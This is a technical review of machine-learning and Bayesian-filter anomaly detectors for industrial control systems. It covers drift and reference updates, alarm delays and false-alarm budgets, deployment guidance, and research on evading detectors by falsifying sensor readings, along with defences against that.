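With the original reference, NSIBF scores far higher than the reconstruction detector TranAD on SWaT (0.836 against 0.428) and WADI (0.886 against 0.583). Comparing these two detectors can't settle whether Bayesian filters cope better with drift than autoencoders do, partly because NSIBF itself contains an autoencoder. TranAD also scores higher than NSIBF on HAI, where the reference stayed valid, and FuSAGNet, which also uses reconstruction, scores slightly higher than NSIBF on SWaT.

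They also differ in their networks, preprocessing and sampling intervals, any of which could affect the result. Leaving SWaT's ten-hour attack out of the scoring raises TranAD's AUC to 0.542, so part of its deficit comes from that one event. On WADI, updating the reference raises TranAD's score to 0.787, closing about two-thirds of the gap to NSIBF's original score. A fairer test would run the same networks with and without a filter, as Feng and Tian did, but on recordings with known drift.

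GeCo's results also show that a model of normal operation can stay valid and still detect attacks poorly. On WADI, its residuals stay small both during normal operation and during many attacks, and its AUC is only 0.675.

### When an update absorbs an attack

A fixed reference for normal operation goes out of date, but an updated one can learn to treat an attack as normal. Shi and colleagues refitted the reference every hour, using a 12-hour window that ended one hour earlier. By the end of SWaT's ten-hour attack, nine of the 12 hours in that window came from the attack. GDN's AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.771 and FuSAGNet's from 0.848 to 0.709.

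The next version, used in the table above, adds a guard that skips the refit if more than 20% of the previous hour's samples have unusually high scores. The guard can hold the reference still for up to 24 hours. It raised FuSAGNet's AUC to 0.920 and brought GDN's back to 0.802, but it didn't help GeCo, whose AUC dropped from 0.887 to 0.518 with or without it. This kind of guard can't keep an attack out of the reference if the attack produces too few high scores.

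Updating only the threshold worked better for one detector and worse for others. These are the recall and false-positive rates on SWaT, where "recent threshold" means the 99th percentile of the past 12 hours' scores and the last column combines such a threshold with the guarded reference:

| Recall / false positives | Training threshold | Recent threshold | Updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
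| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

NSIBF needed little more than a new threshold, while FuSAGNet and GDN also needed a new reference. GeCo did best with no changes. Because the best remedy differed between detectors, an engineer has to test each remedy on the detector in use.

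Refitting the reference after retraining a model can also make detection worse. When Shi and colleagues trained a small addition to GDN on HAI's normal data, GDN's prediction error fell by 27.3%. Average precision, another summary of precision across levels of recall, rose from 0.573 to 0.593 with the old reference but fell to 0.452 with a reference refitted to the new residuals. Engineers who routinely refit every later step after retraining a model could miss such a decline.

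### Updating only when needed

Since updates help some detectors and harm others, Shi and colleagues devised a check that needs no attack labels. It finds the median score in each hour, takes the median of those medians, and divides it by p/2. A result below 3 is a reason to keep the reference, and one above 10 is a reason to consider updating it. Because the check uses medians, a short attack hardly affects the result, but a change that lasts for most of the recording does.

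Seven of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset qualified for updates under the check. Updating improved four of them and made the other three, all on SWaT, slightly worse. It lowered the AUC of all eight combinations that did not qualify. The average AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates everywhere, and 0.809 with updates only for the combinations that qualified. Shi and colleagues had set the limits of 3 and 10 using GDN, but selective updating also gave the other four detectors their highest average AUC, 0.805, compared with 0.759 with no updates and 0.747 with updates everywhere.

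Nearly all of the gain comes from GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD on WADI. GDN's scores there jump in a single step, as they might after a recalibration, and an update can easily correct such a jump. A simpler change, replacing each score with its percentile among scores from an earlier 12-hour window, recovered 80% to 91% of the improvement for these three detectors. The evidence that updating helps is much weaker for gradual drift, or for drift that overlaps with a long attack.

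The check also used the whole test recording to decide whether to update the reference. A working plant would have to decide from the data so far, and an attack that had lasted most of that time could look like drift. On BATADAL, the result of the check was to keep the reference for all three trained copies of GDN, and updating it changed their AUC by no more than 0.055.

The check did badly on short chemical batches from a distillation plant in the NoBOOM collection. It called for an update on 17 recordings, and results improved on five, got worse on eight and changed little on four. Shi and colleagues had shortened the update window to ten minutes for these batches, so the failure may be due as much to the short timescale as to the check.

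For now, a plant's maintenance log may be a safer guide to when the model should be updated. If a sensor's readings jump just after a recorded recalibration, the recalibration is a good reason to update the model. A jump with no matching log entry needs investigating before the model is retrained, because it may come from an attack, and retraining on attack data distorts what the model learns as normal.

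## Whether detectors can meet the timing and reliability demands of a plant

A detector with an up-to-date model must still raise its alarm while someone can act on it, without giving operators too many false alarms. Papers usually report speed as the time a model takes to process one input, often a few milliseconds, but this is normally the smallest part of the delay between the start of an anomaly and the alarm.

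### Four delays before an alarm

The wait has four parts:

- **Sampling.** A change that begins just after one reading stays invisible until the next. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control centre collects data from its field devices.
- **Filling a window.** A model that judges 30 samples at a time needs 30 samples.
- **Computing.** The model has to calculate a score.
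- **Waiting for enough evidence.** Many detectors hold back until several scores in a row are high, or until a running total such as CUSUM reaches its limit.

Suppose a model takes 2 milliseconds to process a window of 30 samples taken one second apart. If each window starts where the last one ended, an anomaly that begins just after a window opens will not reach the model for almost 30 seconds, and processing adds only 2 milliseconds to that delay. At one sample a minute, the same window would take half an hour to fill.

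Most detectors use overlapping windows, so the newest sample reaches the model straight away, but it is only one of many in the window. Suppose a detector's score is the squared error averaged over 30 samples, with a normal value of 1 and an alarm threshold of 3. An anomaly that raises the squared error to 7 pushes the average past the threshold on the eleventh anomalous sample, while one that raises it to 100 does so on the first. Long windows therefore mainly delay alarms for moderate anomalies. After a restart, however, the detector has to wait for a full window whatever the anomaly's size.

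Computing time can have little effect on how early a detector raises an alarm. In the SWaT attack that slowly manipulated a water level, the Kalman filter with the divergence score raised its alarm 44.5 seconds before TranAD. It saved only 75 milliseconds of computing per step, so nearly all of its lead came from needing less evidence to raise an alarm.

### How much time a plant allows

Control loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. A motor controller might repeat every 1 to 10 milliseconds, so it completes between 3,000 and 30,000 cycles while a detector collects 30 seconds of data. If a fault can wreck the motor within a few cycles, the alarm will come too late to prevent the damage and can only help explain it. Kelly and Chamon's detector had a delay of 0.8 milliseconds in simulation, which would suit such equipment, but it uses electrical noise that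 ordinary telemetry doesn't capture.

A tank allows far more time. If the level rises by 5 millimetres a minute, as in the earlier example, and the water is 250 millimetres below the rim, operators have 50 minutes before it overflows. A 30-second delay uses 2.5 millimetres of that margin. Engineers can make the same estimate for other equipment by dividing the safety margin by the fastest plausible rate of change. The resulting time must cover all four delays and the time people need to respond.

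CISA notes that timing limits matter more when an AI system takes part in control. If a detector only monitors the process, a late result delays the message to the operator, but the ordinary controllers keep working. If it can shut a valve, a late command may arrive after the process has already changed, and a false alarm can stop production.

If a detector acts on the plant, its slowest response matters more than its average. NIST warns that many control systems can't tolerate much delay or jitter (variation in the delay). A program that usually responds in 2 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200 is fine for an operator's screen but unusable inside a 10-millisecond control loop. Most papers report only average computing times, which aren't enough to show whether a detector is safe to use in such a loop.

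Hazardous plants often have a separate safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. According to NIST, engineers often keep this system independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in one doesn't disable the other. With such a system in place, a learned detector can give early warning without being the last defence.

### What the official guidance recommends

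The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners favours detectors that advise, and recommends limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop because of safety and delay. A person can't approve a command within 10 milliseconds, so following this advice in a fast loop means leaving the response to conventional automation. The guidance also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

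The agencies recommend one-way links and audited buffers for sending data to detectors outside the control network, which can add a fifth delay. If a buffer forwards data once a minute, some readings are a minute old when the model receives them. That would hardly matter for the tank. A strictly one-way link also prevents the detector from sending commands back, which limits the harm a false alarm can do.

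CISA advises plants to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they revert to conventional automation or manual control. Incident plans should explain how to bypass the system. Operators should keep practising manual operation and learn to check the system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear. Testing should start away from production and move to more realistic equipment before the system goes live.

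The guidance is less specific about alarm errors. Its fictional example about generator maintenance requires erroneous alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for operators to act on them, but doesn't specify how rare. The guidance also tells operators to compare the number of false positives with the number of true positives they can expect.

In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) began a revision of the 2023 guide and proposed new or expanded guidance on behavioural anomaly detection and machine learning.

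### What each method costs to run

Counting multiplications gives a rough comparison of the computing each method needs. The figures below are for one decision and leave out minor operations.

| Detector | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Small autoencoder with layers of 38, 24, 12, 6, 12, 24 and 38 units | 2,544 |
| Kalman filter with fixed gains, 12 hidden states and 51 signals, including the chi-squared score | about 4,000 |
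| LSTM autoencoder with 30 signals and 100-sample windows | about 7 million |
| RL agent with a table of 512 values | almost none, but a Kalman filter must run first |

A simple autoencoder can therefore need as little computation as a Kalman filter. TranAD needs far more than the filter because it uses a transformer, so we can infer little about small autoencoders from that gap. Window length greatly affects how much computation an LSTM needs, because it repeats its calculations for every sample in the window.

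Bayesian filters can also require a lot of computation. An unscented filter with 12 hidden states has to pass 25 points through its model at every step, and a particle filter with 500 particles has to make 500 predictions. If the model is a neural network, each point or particle requires a separate run of the network.

RL usually adds computation on top of what another detector already needs. Zhang and colleagues' agent, which chose among five detectors on SWaT, needed all five to run first. Training an agent can take hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes, but that happens before deployment and doesn't delay an alarm.

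A modern single-board computer can easily handle even 7 million multiplications a second, so computing power rarely rules out a method in a slow plant. But NIST says that control equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer and may have no computing power to spare. Some vendors also withdraw support if a plant installs third-party software without their approval. Running the detector on a separate small computer that reads a copy of the data avoids both problems, and the controller keeps running if that computer crashes.

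### Detectors on small devices

Two studies tested detectors intended for small devices. In *Ti-iLSTM*, Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026) ran an LSTM classifier on a physical PLC built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. In an undergraduate thesis, *Temporal State-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control System*, Anik, Ontu and colleagues (2026) tested an LSTM autoencoder for WADI on a simulated Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor.

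| | Ti-iLSTM | WADI autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Physical PLC with 4 GB of memory | Simulated Jetson Nano |
| Input | 10 signals, 5 to 10 samples | 30 signals, 100 samples |
| Time per decision | Not reported for the PLC | 1.84 ms (simulated) |
| Memory | 709 MB | 186 MB (simulated) |
| Power | Not measured | 5.38 W (simulated) |

The Ti-iLSTM network has 16 LSTM units and ten inputs, which gives it about 1,700 weights, or 7 kilobytes. Nearly all of the 709 megabytes must therefore belong to other software, probably Python and the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Fährmann and colleagues' smallest network for SWaT is also small, at 68 kilobytes. A compiled version of either network might fit on a much smaller controller, but nobody has shown this for Ti-iLSTM.

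Joshi and colleagues' memory figures are also unreliable for comparing settings. Memory use on their development laptop rose from 1,063 to 1,355 megabytes as they raised the alarm threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. The threshold is a single number, so raising it can't account for another 292 megabytes, and the program was probably accumulating memory from one test to the next. A detector that did this in a plant would eventually crash. The study used logged data and left hard real-time delay and power use for later work, so it shows that the network runs on such a PLC but not that it keeps up with a live process.

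The high F1 scores, 0.981 on SWaT and 0.957 on WADI, don't measure how well the network detects attacks, because Joshi and colleagues replaced the datasets' attack labels with labels from three rules. The rules mark a sample as anomalous if a pump runs while the tank level stays still, if a valve is open without any flow, or if a sensor doesn't respond when its actuator changes state. A PLC could check these rules directly in a few lines of code. The rules label 60% of the WADI test samples as anomalous, although attacks make up under 6% of that dataset, so flagging every test sample would score an F1 of 0.75.

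The WADI autoencoder detects real labelled attacks with an F1 of 0.702. Its computing time of 1.84 milliseconds is a tiny part of the delay, because filling a window of 100 one-second samples takes 100 seconds. A lower-precision version of the network cut simulated memory to 124 megabytes and simulated power to 4.73 watts, but reduced computing time only to 1.69 milliseconds.

There is also some doubt about which network these figures describe, because the layers that Anik and colleagues list contain about 70,000 weights, whereas their abstract gives a million. Someone would need to run the network on a real Jetson Nano before relying on the figures.

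### From 864 false flags to a usable alarm

At one sample a second, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 864 false flags a day. The WADI autoencoder wrongly flagged 632 of 32,268 normal windows, or 2%. Anik and colleagues call this rate very low, but at one window a second it would produce about 1,700 false flags a day.

Requiring several flags in a row removes many of these, though how many depends on whether the false flags are scattered or clumped. The table assumes a 1% false-positive rate and compares independent flags with flags that have a 90% chance of being followed by another. Each unbroken run of flags that reaches the required length counts as one alarm.

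| Flags required in a row | False alarms a day, independent | False alarms a day, clumped | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 86 | none |
| 3 | 0.09 | 70 | 2 seconds |
| 10 | almost none | 33 | 9 seconds |
| 30 | almost none | 4 | 29 seconds |
| 60 | almost none | 0.2 | 59 seconds |

Plant readings are strongly correlated from one second to the next, so the clumped column is the more realistic guide. With clumped flags, waiting two extra seconds removes fewer than a fifth of false alarms, and cutting them to one a week requires a wait of about a minute. If the flags were independent, the two-second wait would be enough to cut false alarms to about one every 12 days. In the DAICS results on SWaT, ignoring alarms shorter than five seconds still left about two interventions an hour, which is consistent with clumping.

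Requiring a run of consecutive flagged samples also makes detectors miss events. An anomaly that ends before the run is complete never raises an alarm, and one unflagged sample in the middle restarts the count. DAICS missed five more SWaT attacks when its cutoff rose from 5 to 20 seconds. CUSUM is more flexible because a large deviation reaches the alarm limit quickly, while a small one has to last longer.

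Because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false even with the best setting in the table. Requiring 60 flags produces 0.17 false alarms a day before rounding, or about 63 a year. If the plant has one real attack a year and the detector catches it, one alarm in 64 is an attack. Requiring only 30 flags lowers that to about one in 1,500, and if each false alarm takes half an hour to check, someone would spend two hours a day on them. Equipment faults are more common than attacks, so more of the alarms would be worth investigating if the detector can also catch faults.

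### Missing readings and silent detectors

Sensors and networks sometimes fail to deliver a reading, and most neural detectors can't calculate a score without one. Anik and colleagues prepared the WADI data by repeating the last value across gaps of up to five samples and using linear interpolation for gaps of six to 30. They deleted longer gaps and dropped sensors missing more than 30% of their readings.

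Drawing a line across a gap works for a stored recording, but in a live plant the detector would have to wait up to 30 seconds for the next reading. Repeating the last value avoids the wait but makes the data look like those from a frozen sensor. If a tank is rising by 2 millimetres a second, the repeated level is 10 millimetres too low after five missing samples, which could set off an alarm.

A Kalman filter handles missing readings more naturally. It skips the correction and keeps predicting, and the uncertainty grows with each step. In the earlier example of a wandering tank level, the 99% limit on the innovation is 5.2 millimetres. After nine missing readings, the variance of the next innovation rises from 4 to 13, and the limit widens to 9.3 millimetres. The filter becomes less sensitive for a while, but it doesn't flag the gap as an anomaly. This is an advantage in a plant with unreliable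 communications, provided that the noise model is right.

Whatever the method, lost data need their own alarm. A broken link can hide a fault, and an attacker may have broken it.

A crashed detector is easy to overlook because it raises no alarms, just like a working one in a healthy plant. A detector that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. A regular signal confirming that the detector is running would reveal a crash. The signal should also include the time of the latest reading, to reveal a detector that is running but has stopped receiving new data. Replaying a recorded anomaly through a separate copy of the detector would check the rest of the detection process.

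Fixing a detector may take longer in a plant than in an office. NIST says that plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting equipment may be unacceptable. This is another reason to run the detector on a separate computer, which engineers can restart without disrupting the process.

### Does the alarm name the right sensor?

After an alarm, operators need to know where to look. Fung, Zeng and Bauer point out in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that detectors based on machine learning don't identify which sensor or actuator was manipulated. Researchers have proposed attribution methods, which estimate how much each signal contributed to the alarm, but Fung and colleagues considered it unclear how well these work in practice.

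Control loops can make the largest error a misleading guide to the source of an anomaly. Suppose a faulty sensor wrongly indicates that a tank is nearly full. The PLC shuts the inlet valve, the flow stops, and the true level begins to fall. The valve and flow meter are working properly, but their readings may look more unusual than the false level does. This may partly explain why Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder had the attacked signal among its largest errors in only four of seven BATADAL attacks.

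A Bayesian filter also gives an error for each sensor and can scale it by the expected uncertainty. But one false reading changes the estimated state, which changes the predictions for other sensors. An RL agent that only decides whether to raise an alarm does not diagnose the fault, so operators must rely on the underlying detector for that.

Woo and colleagues tried to explain alarms with a language model. Their method, SCDT, groups normal 30-sample windows by sensor and actuator settings and records the usual range of 13 features, such as the lowest reading and the slope in each third of the window. A live window that fits none of the normal patterns triggers an alarm. SCDT then passes the features and the expected behaviour to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to explain which relation between a sensor and an actuator has broken down.

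Woo and colleagues demonstrated this on a SWaT attack in which somebody forced the inlet valve MV-101 open until the tank overflowed. The method identified MV-101 and the pump P-101 as the most likely causes of the abnormal level on LIT-101. According to the attack log, MV-101 was the target, so an operator would have had a good place to start. But this is one example, and they don't report how often the method identifies the right device in the other attacks.

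SCDT is described as real-time, but no processing times are given. In the example, a sustained alarm began about 80 seconds after the labelled start of the attack. The method takes its actuator settings from the start of each window, so if a valve moves partway through, it compares the new sensor readings with what was normal for the old setting.

The language model normally explains a decision that the rules have already made, so a slow or wrong explanation needn't delay the alarm. But when no pattern matches clearly, the model makes the final decision. A plant following CISA's advice could instead send unclear cases to an operator, marked as uncertain.

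### Evidence from working plants

*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people who work on protecting these systems. They often struggled with tasks that come after detection, such as finding the cause of an alarm. AI-based detectors aren't commonly used in practice, and the barriers include limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Eighteen interviews can't show how many plants use such detectors, but they suggest that a slightly higher F1 score would do little to persuade operators to adopt one.

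Limited monitoring makes adoption even harder. In a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, only about one in eight organisations could observe every stage of an attack on their control systems. Monitoring dropped sharply at the controllers and field devices, which produce the telemetry these detectors need.

There is little published evidence from operating plants. NIST has demonstrated behavioural anomaly detection for manufacturers, the GlaxoSmithKline study tested an LSTM autoencoder on production data, and Janjua and colleagues tested predictions, though not alarms, at a working drinking-water plant. None of these studies reports how many alarms a detector raised over months of live operation, how many were right and how long operators spent on them.

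Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which operators can examine how the model works. Such a pilot could also supply the missing figures if the detector ran alongside the existing alarms for several months, without controlling anything, while operators recorded the cause of every alarm and noted every fault the detector missed.

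## How the methods hold up when readings are falsified

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters sensor readings while the detector is running to keep it from raising an alarm. High scores on SWaT, WADI or HAI are weak evidence that a detector can resist evasion, because the attacks in those datasets were not designed to get past the detectors later tested on them. Studies of evasion reach conflicting results, largely because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants.

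### Why a plant differs from an image

Interest in evasion grew out of work on images. Researchers found that changing a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. The attacker can change each pixel separately and succeeds if the network gives the wrong label.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) point out in *No Need to Know Physics* that false sensor readings have to agree with other sensors and change over time in a way the process allows, including when the falsification starts and stops. They compare this to replaying old security-camera footage of a public place, where anyone who can see the real weather may notice the mismatch. In a plant, a false tank level can conflict with readings from a flow meter that the attacker can't reach. If the controller also receives the false level, it responds by adjusting valves and pumps, which changes other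 readings too.

An attacker who falsifies readings usually wants to cause a physical effect, such as an overflow, as well as evade detection. A false reading that looks entirely normal may fool the detector without doing any damage.

### Conflicting results for learned detectors

Attackers can evade autoencoders and other deep-learning detectors by falsifying readings, sometimes while controlling only some of the signals, according to the research reviewed in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* and by Erba and Tippenhauer.

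Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors of other kinds, all published at leading security conferences and built without physical equations. They assumed an attacker who had no physical model of the plant but could falsify sensor values on their way from the controllers to the SCADA system. Three of the detectors were vulnerable, with recall falling as low as zero. Erba and Tippenhauer attribute the fourth detector's resistance to the kinds of consistency it checks. A person could have spotted the false readings by looking at them, so even a basic display of the raw signals would have given some protection.

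Kravchik and Shabtai got a more encouraging result against a much better-informed attacker, who knew the detector's training data, inputs, design and weights. They started from a SWaT attack in which a falsely high reading from the level sensor LIT-301 causes the plant to drain a tank too far. The attacker could drain the tank undetected when the detector modelled only that sensor, but not when it modelled one more signal as well. This was true whether the detector was a convolutional network or an autoencoder. For some other attacks, even a detector that modelled a single signal forced the attacker to give up the physical effect to stay hidden.

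The two studies may both be right, because the false readings serve different purposes. In Kravchik and Shabtai's example, the false level causes the damage. The controller acts on it, so a reading that looks normal leads to normal control. In Erba and Tippenhauer's setting, the attacker can disturb the process by other means, such as sending commands to the actuators, and falsifies only the copy of the data that the detector receives. Hiding the attack therefore doesn't weaken it. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, though the studies also tested different detectors.

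Where a detector is placed affects how easily an attacker can deceive it. A detector that relies on SCADA data is vulnerable to an attacker who can alter those data without affecting control. One that receives the same readings as the PLC is harder to deceive, because any false reading sent to it also reaches the PLC.

Kravchik and Shabtai tested only attacks already in the dataset, and their failure to find a harmful set of readings that escapes detection doesn't prove that none exists. They also used the neural network's predictions to represent the plant, although its training data included no attack conditions. They recommend repeating the tests on a real system.

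An attacker who knows the plant's model exactly and can alter every command and reading can make the readings statistically identical to normal ones. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) explains this for linear systems. No autoencoder, filter or RL agent can detect such an attack from those readings alone. Physical relations help only if the attacker can't reach some of the signals or lacks some knowledge of the plant.

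### Informed attackers on a real plant

Few attackers have that much knowledge and access. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compares attackers with different levels of knowledge. The least informed knows only each signal's normal range. The next also knows the physics and how the signals are linked. Neither moves a reading outside its permitted range, so a simple limit alarm wouldn't catch either.

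Blakely applied the same kinds of disturbance to recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility, then ran 11 detectors on the results. The detectors could flag at most 0.1% of normal samples. Against the second type of attacker on the simulator, classical methods caught every case of six of the seven disturbances, while neural detectors reached a detection rate of 89% or more on only two. On the real plant, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and disturbance, and the neural detectors did worst.

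The detectors ranked similarly on both processes, so a simulator may help an engineer choose one, but it is a poor guide to how many attacks that detector will catch. Blakely's attackers also didn't adjust their disturbances to the detector, and disturbances adjusted in this way would probably be harder to detect.

### How much a hidden attack can do to a Bayesian filter

For Bayesian filters, Murguia and Ruths derive an upper bound on how far an undetected attack can push the plant from its proper state. They assume that the attacker can replace readings between the sensors and the controller and can keep the detection test from ever raising an alarm.

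The bound exists because a Kalman filter corrects its estimate by the gain times the innovation, so a test that limits the innovation also limits each correction. In the earlier tank example, the gain is 0.5 and a chi-squared test set for 1% false alarms allows innovations of up to 5.2 millimetres, so a hidden attack can shift the estimate by at most 2.6 millimetres per sample. Cutting false alarms to one a day raises the innovation limit to nearly 9 millimetres and the largest hidden shift to about 4.4 millimetres per sample.

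CUSUM offers a better trade-off against long attacks. The average score can't stay above its allowance for long without raising an alarm. With an allowance of 2 and an innovation variance of 4, an undetected attack can't keep the typical innovation above √(2 × 4) = 2.8 millimetres, or the typical shift above 1.4 millimetres, over a long period. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms without changing these long-run limits, but it allows a larger disturbance for a short time. Murguia and Ruths also find an advantage in using past measurements.

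Small shifts can still add up. If the plant's behaviour removes 10% of any estimation error at each sample, the error can't exceed ten times the largest shift. But if the level can wander freely, nothing removes the error and it can keep growing. Extra measurements would limit this only if the attacker can't falsify them too.

For larger systems, the exact set of errors that a hidden attack could cause is generally too hard to calculate. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) encloses it in an ellipsoid instead. The ellipsoid gives an upper limit on the errors for systems that fit the model, but may overstate the danger.

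*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) gives guarantees on both false alarms and missed attacks. They hold with high probability for linear systems with light-tailed noise, Gaussian or not, and for certain classes of attacker. Guarantees on missed attacks are rare, but a plant can rely on this one only if its attacker belongs to one of those classes.

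Researchers have also added checks for patterns that a size limit misses. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a detector that compares each chi-squared score with a reference value, such as the score's normal median, and records only whether it is higher or lower. Under normal conditions, about half the scores should be on each side of the median. One counter goes up by one for each high score and down by one for each low score, but never below zero. When it reaches a limit, it records an event and resets. A second counter does the same for low scores.

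With a limit of three, the first counter should record an event every 12 samples on average. In the earlier example of a frozen level sensor, every score settles at 4, far above the normal median of 0.45, so an event occurs about every three samples. The detector responds to this higher frequency even though each score is below the 99% limit. The counter for low scores could also reveal falsified readings that are too smooth.

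Bonczek and Bezzo combine a sign-counting check with CUSUM, because counting signs ignores how large the scores are. They assume an attacker who knows the system model and the noise and stays within the usual limits. Their tests used a simulated ground vehicle and don't establish how the check would perform on a plant's correlated and non-Gaussian residuals.

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* tested its divergence score on plant data, but not against attacks designed to evade the score.

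### Little evidence on reinforcement learning

Few studies have tested RL detectors directly. One of them, *Baiting AI* (2026), trained an agent to decide whether each window of data needed inspection. The reward penalised missed attacks and mismatches in timing between actuator commands and the process's response. The agent improved recall, but combining it with three neural networks and adversarial training gave the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms. RL may therefore be a useful part of a defence, but there is no good evidence that it is enough alone.

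Koley and colleagues also trained their agent against simulated attacks, but on a vehicle controller. No published test shows how it would handle a new attacker in a plant. An agent that chooses among other detectors, like Zhang and colleagues', has the weaknesses of those detectors.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Guarantee | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constraints | An alarm if readings clearly break a listed relation | Building and updating the relations | Water data, including BATADAL |
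| Independent sensors | None in general, but the attacker has more readings to match | Equipment and maintenance | Concealed attacks in BATADAL; an inverted pendulum |
| Varying the dynamics | Expected detection strength, if the attacker doesn't know a secret | Extra equipment or worse control | Simulations |
| Adversarial training | A limited change in score, under conditions | More training, perhaps lower sensitivity | General time-series benchmark |
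| Certified smoothing | The same decision after any small enough change, with 99.9% confidence | About 1,000 runs of the detector per decision | General datasets, including one on water |

A detector can check readings against known physical relations, regardless of how often a pattern occurred in training. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds features based on conservation laws to a neural network. On the BATADAL dataset, F1 rose from 0.946 to 0.979 and the average time to detection fell from 1.61 to 1.44 hours. Removing the physical features hurt performance more than removing any other part. BATADAL includes attacks that conceal some readings, but none designed to evade this detector.

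*PIA* (2026) uses a language model only at the design stage, to propose physical relations for a plant. The running detector is therefore a short, fixed list of calculations that an engineer can review. It needs little computing power, but somebody has to revise the list and check it against normal data when the plant changes. An attacker can still satisfy every relation on the list by falsifying all the readings involved.

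An extra sensor can make an attack much harder to hide if it has its own connection to the detector, since an attacker who controls a shared link could alter both sensors' readings. In BATADAL, readings that the attacker hadn't replayed revealed the concealed attacks. This is good evidence for adding measurements, although it comes from a simulation.

More sensors also make it possible to work out which one is giving false readings. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, feed alarms into a Bayesian network that estimates which sensors an attacker has compromised. Their system deliberately disturbs the process slightly to help identify the compromised sensors, then stops using the suspect ones. On an inverted pendulum, it clearly outperformed other methods, especially during long attacks. A plant would need enough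 trustworthy sensors left to keep running, and its operators would have to accept the disturbances.

Changing a system's dynamics over time can stop an attacker from predicting what the readings should be. A related method, watermarking, adds small secret variations to control commands and checks that the sensor readings reflect them. Griffioen and colleagues warn that watermarking can fail against an attacker who knows the plant's model. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) adds that a watermark strong enough to work may disturb control too much in a safety-critical plant.

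Griffioen and colleagues propose changing the system's dynamics according to a secret random sequence. In their simplest design, the plant switches between several modes, which can make control worse. Another design attaches extra equipment, such as circuits with variable resistors, whose behaviour depends on both the plant and the secret sequence. The original controller can then stay as it is. A third design adds sensor responses that become large and unpredictable when someone pushes the plant out of its normal range. In the last two designs, the attacker can change every command and reading and knows the original plant but not the secret sequence.

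These designs address the theoretical limit on detecting a fully informed attacker. But the evidence comes from simulations, and the protection disappears if the attacker learns the secret. Few operators would want to change a working process at random, so the version with separate equipment seems more practical.

A plant can also vary its network addresses without changing the process. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses an RL agent to change the addresses on SWaT and a learned plant model to block changes that might be unsafe. This cut the success rate of network scans by 85%. No safety violations occurred in 50 runs, which still leaves a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the violation rate. Timing variation was 8.9 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, within a limit of 50 milliseconds. These results suggest that an attacker would find it harder to locate the sensors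 and controllers, but they don't show whether a detector would catch readings already falsified.

**Adversarial training** exposes a detector to deliberately difficult inputs. In Hojjati and Armanfard's *ARTA* (2026), one network alters parts of normal recordings to raise an LSTM autoencoder's anomaly score as much as possible, while the autoencoder learns to keep the score low. This mainly protects against false alarms from brief sensor failures. It doesn't train the detector on attacks disguised as normal operation, and could make it less sensitive to them.

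Hojjati and Armanfard prove that the change in score is at most

L · ε · ‖M‖₁,

where L limits how quickly the score can change, ε is the largest change to any reading, and ‖M‖₁ measures how much of the window a mask leaves in place. The bound is tight when the mask replaces most of the window with average values. In operation, however, the detector receives the whole window, so the bound is much looser. Detection improved on a general benchmark, but the paper gives no global guarantee of robustness.

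*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee through certified smoothing. The detector adds random noise to 1,000 copies of each window, scores them all and uses the median. The guarantee assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the detector and unlimited computing power, but it limits how far the altered window can be from the original.

A small change to the window can move the median only by a limited amount. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a change of total size 0.25 (the square root of the summed squared changes) can't move the median outside the range between the original 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile is above the threshold, the alarm will therefore still sound after any such change. Liu and colleagues then convert this limit to dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that allows for small shifts in timing. The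 conversion can reduce the guaranteed range to zero when readings vary quickly.

They also attacked the detectors directly. These are the F1 scores for one of them:

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.525 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.464 |
| Spacecraft (MSL) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.784 |
| Single signal (UCR-1) | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.948 |

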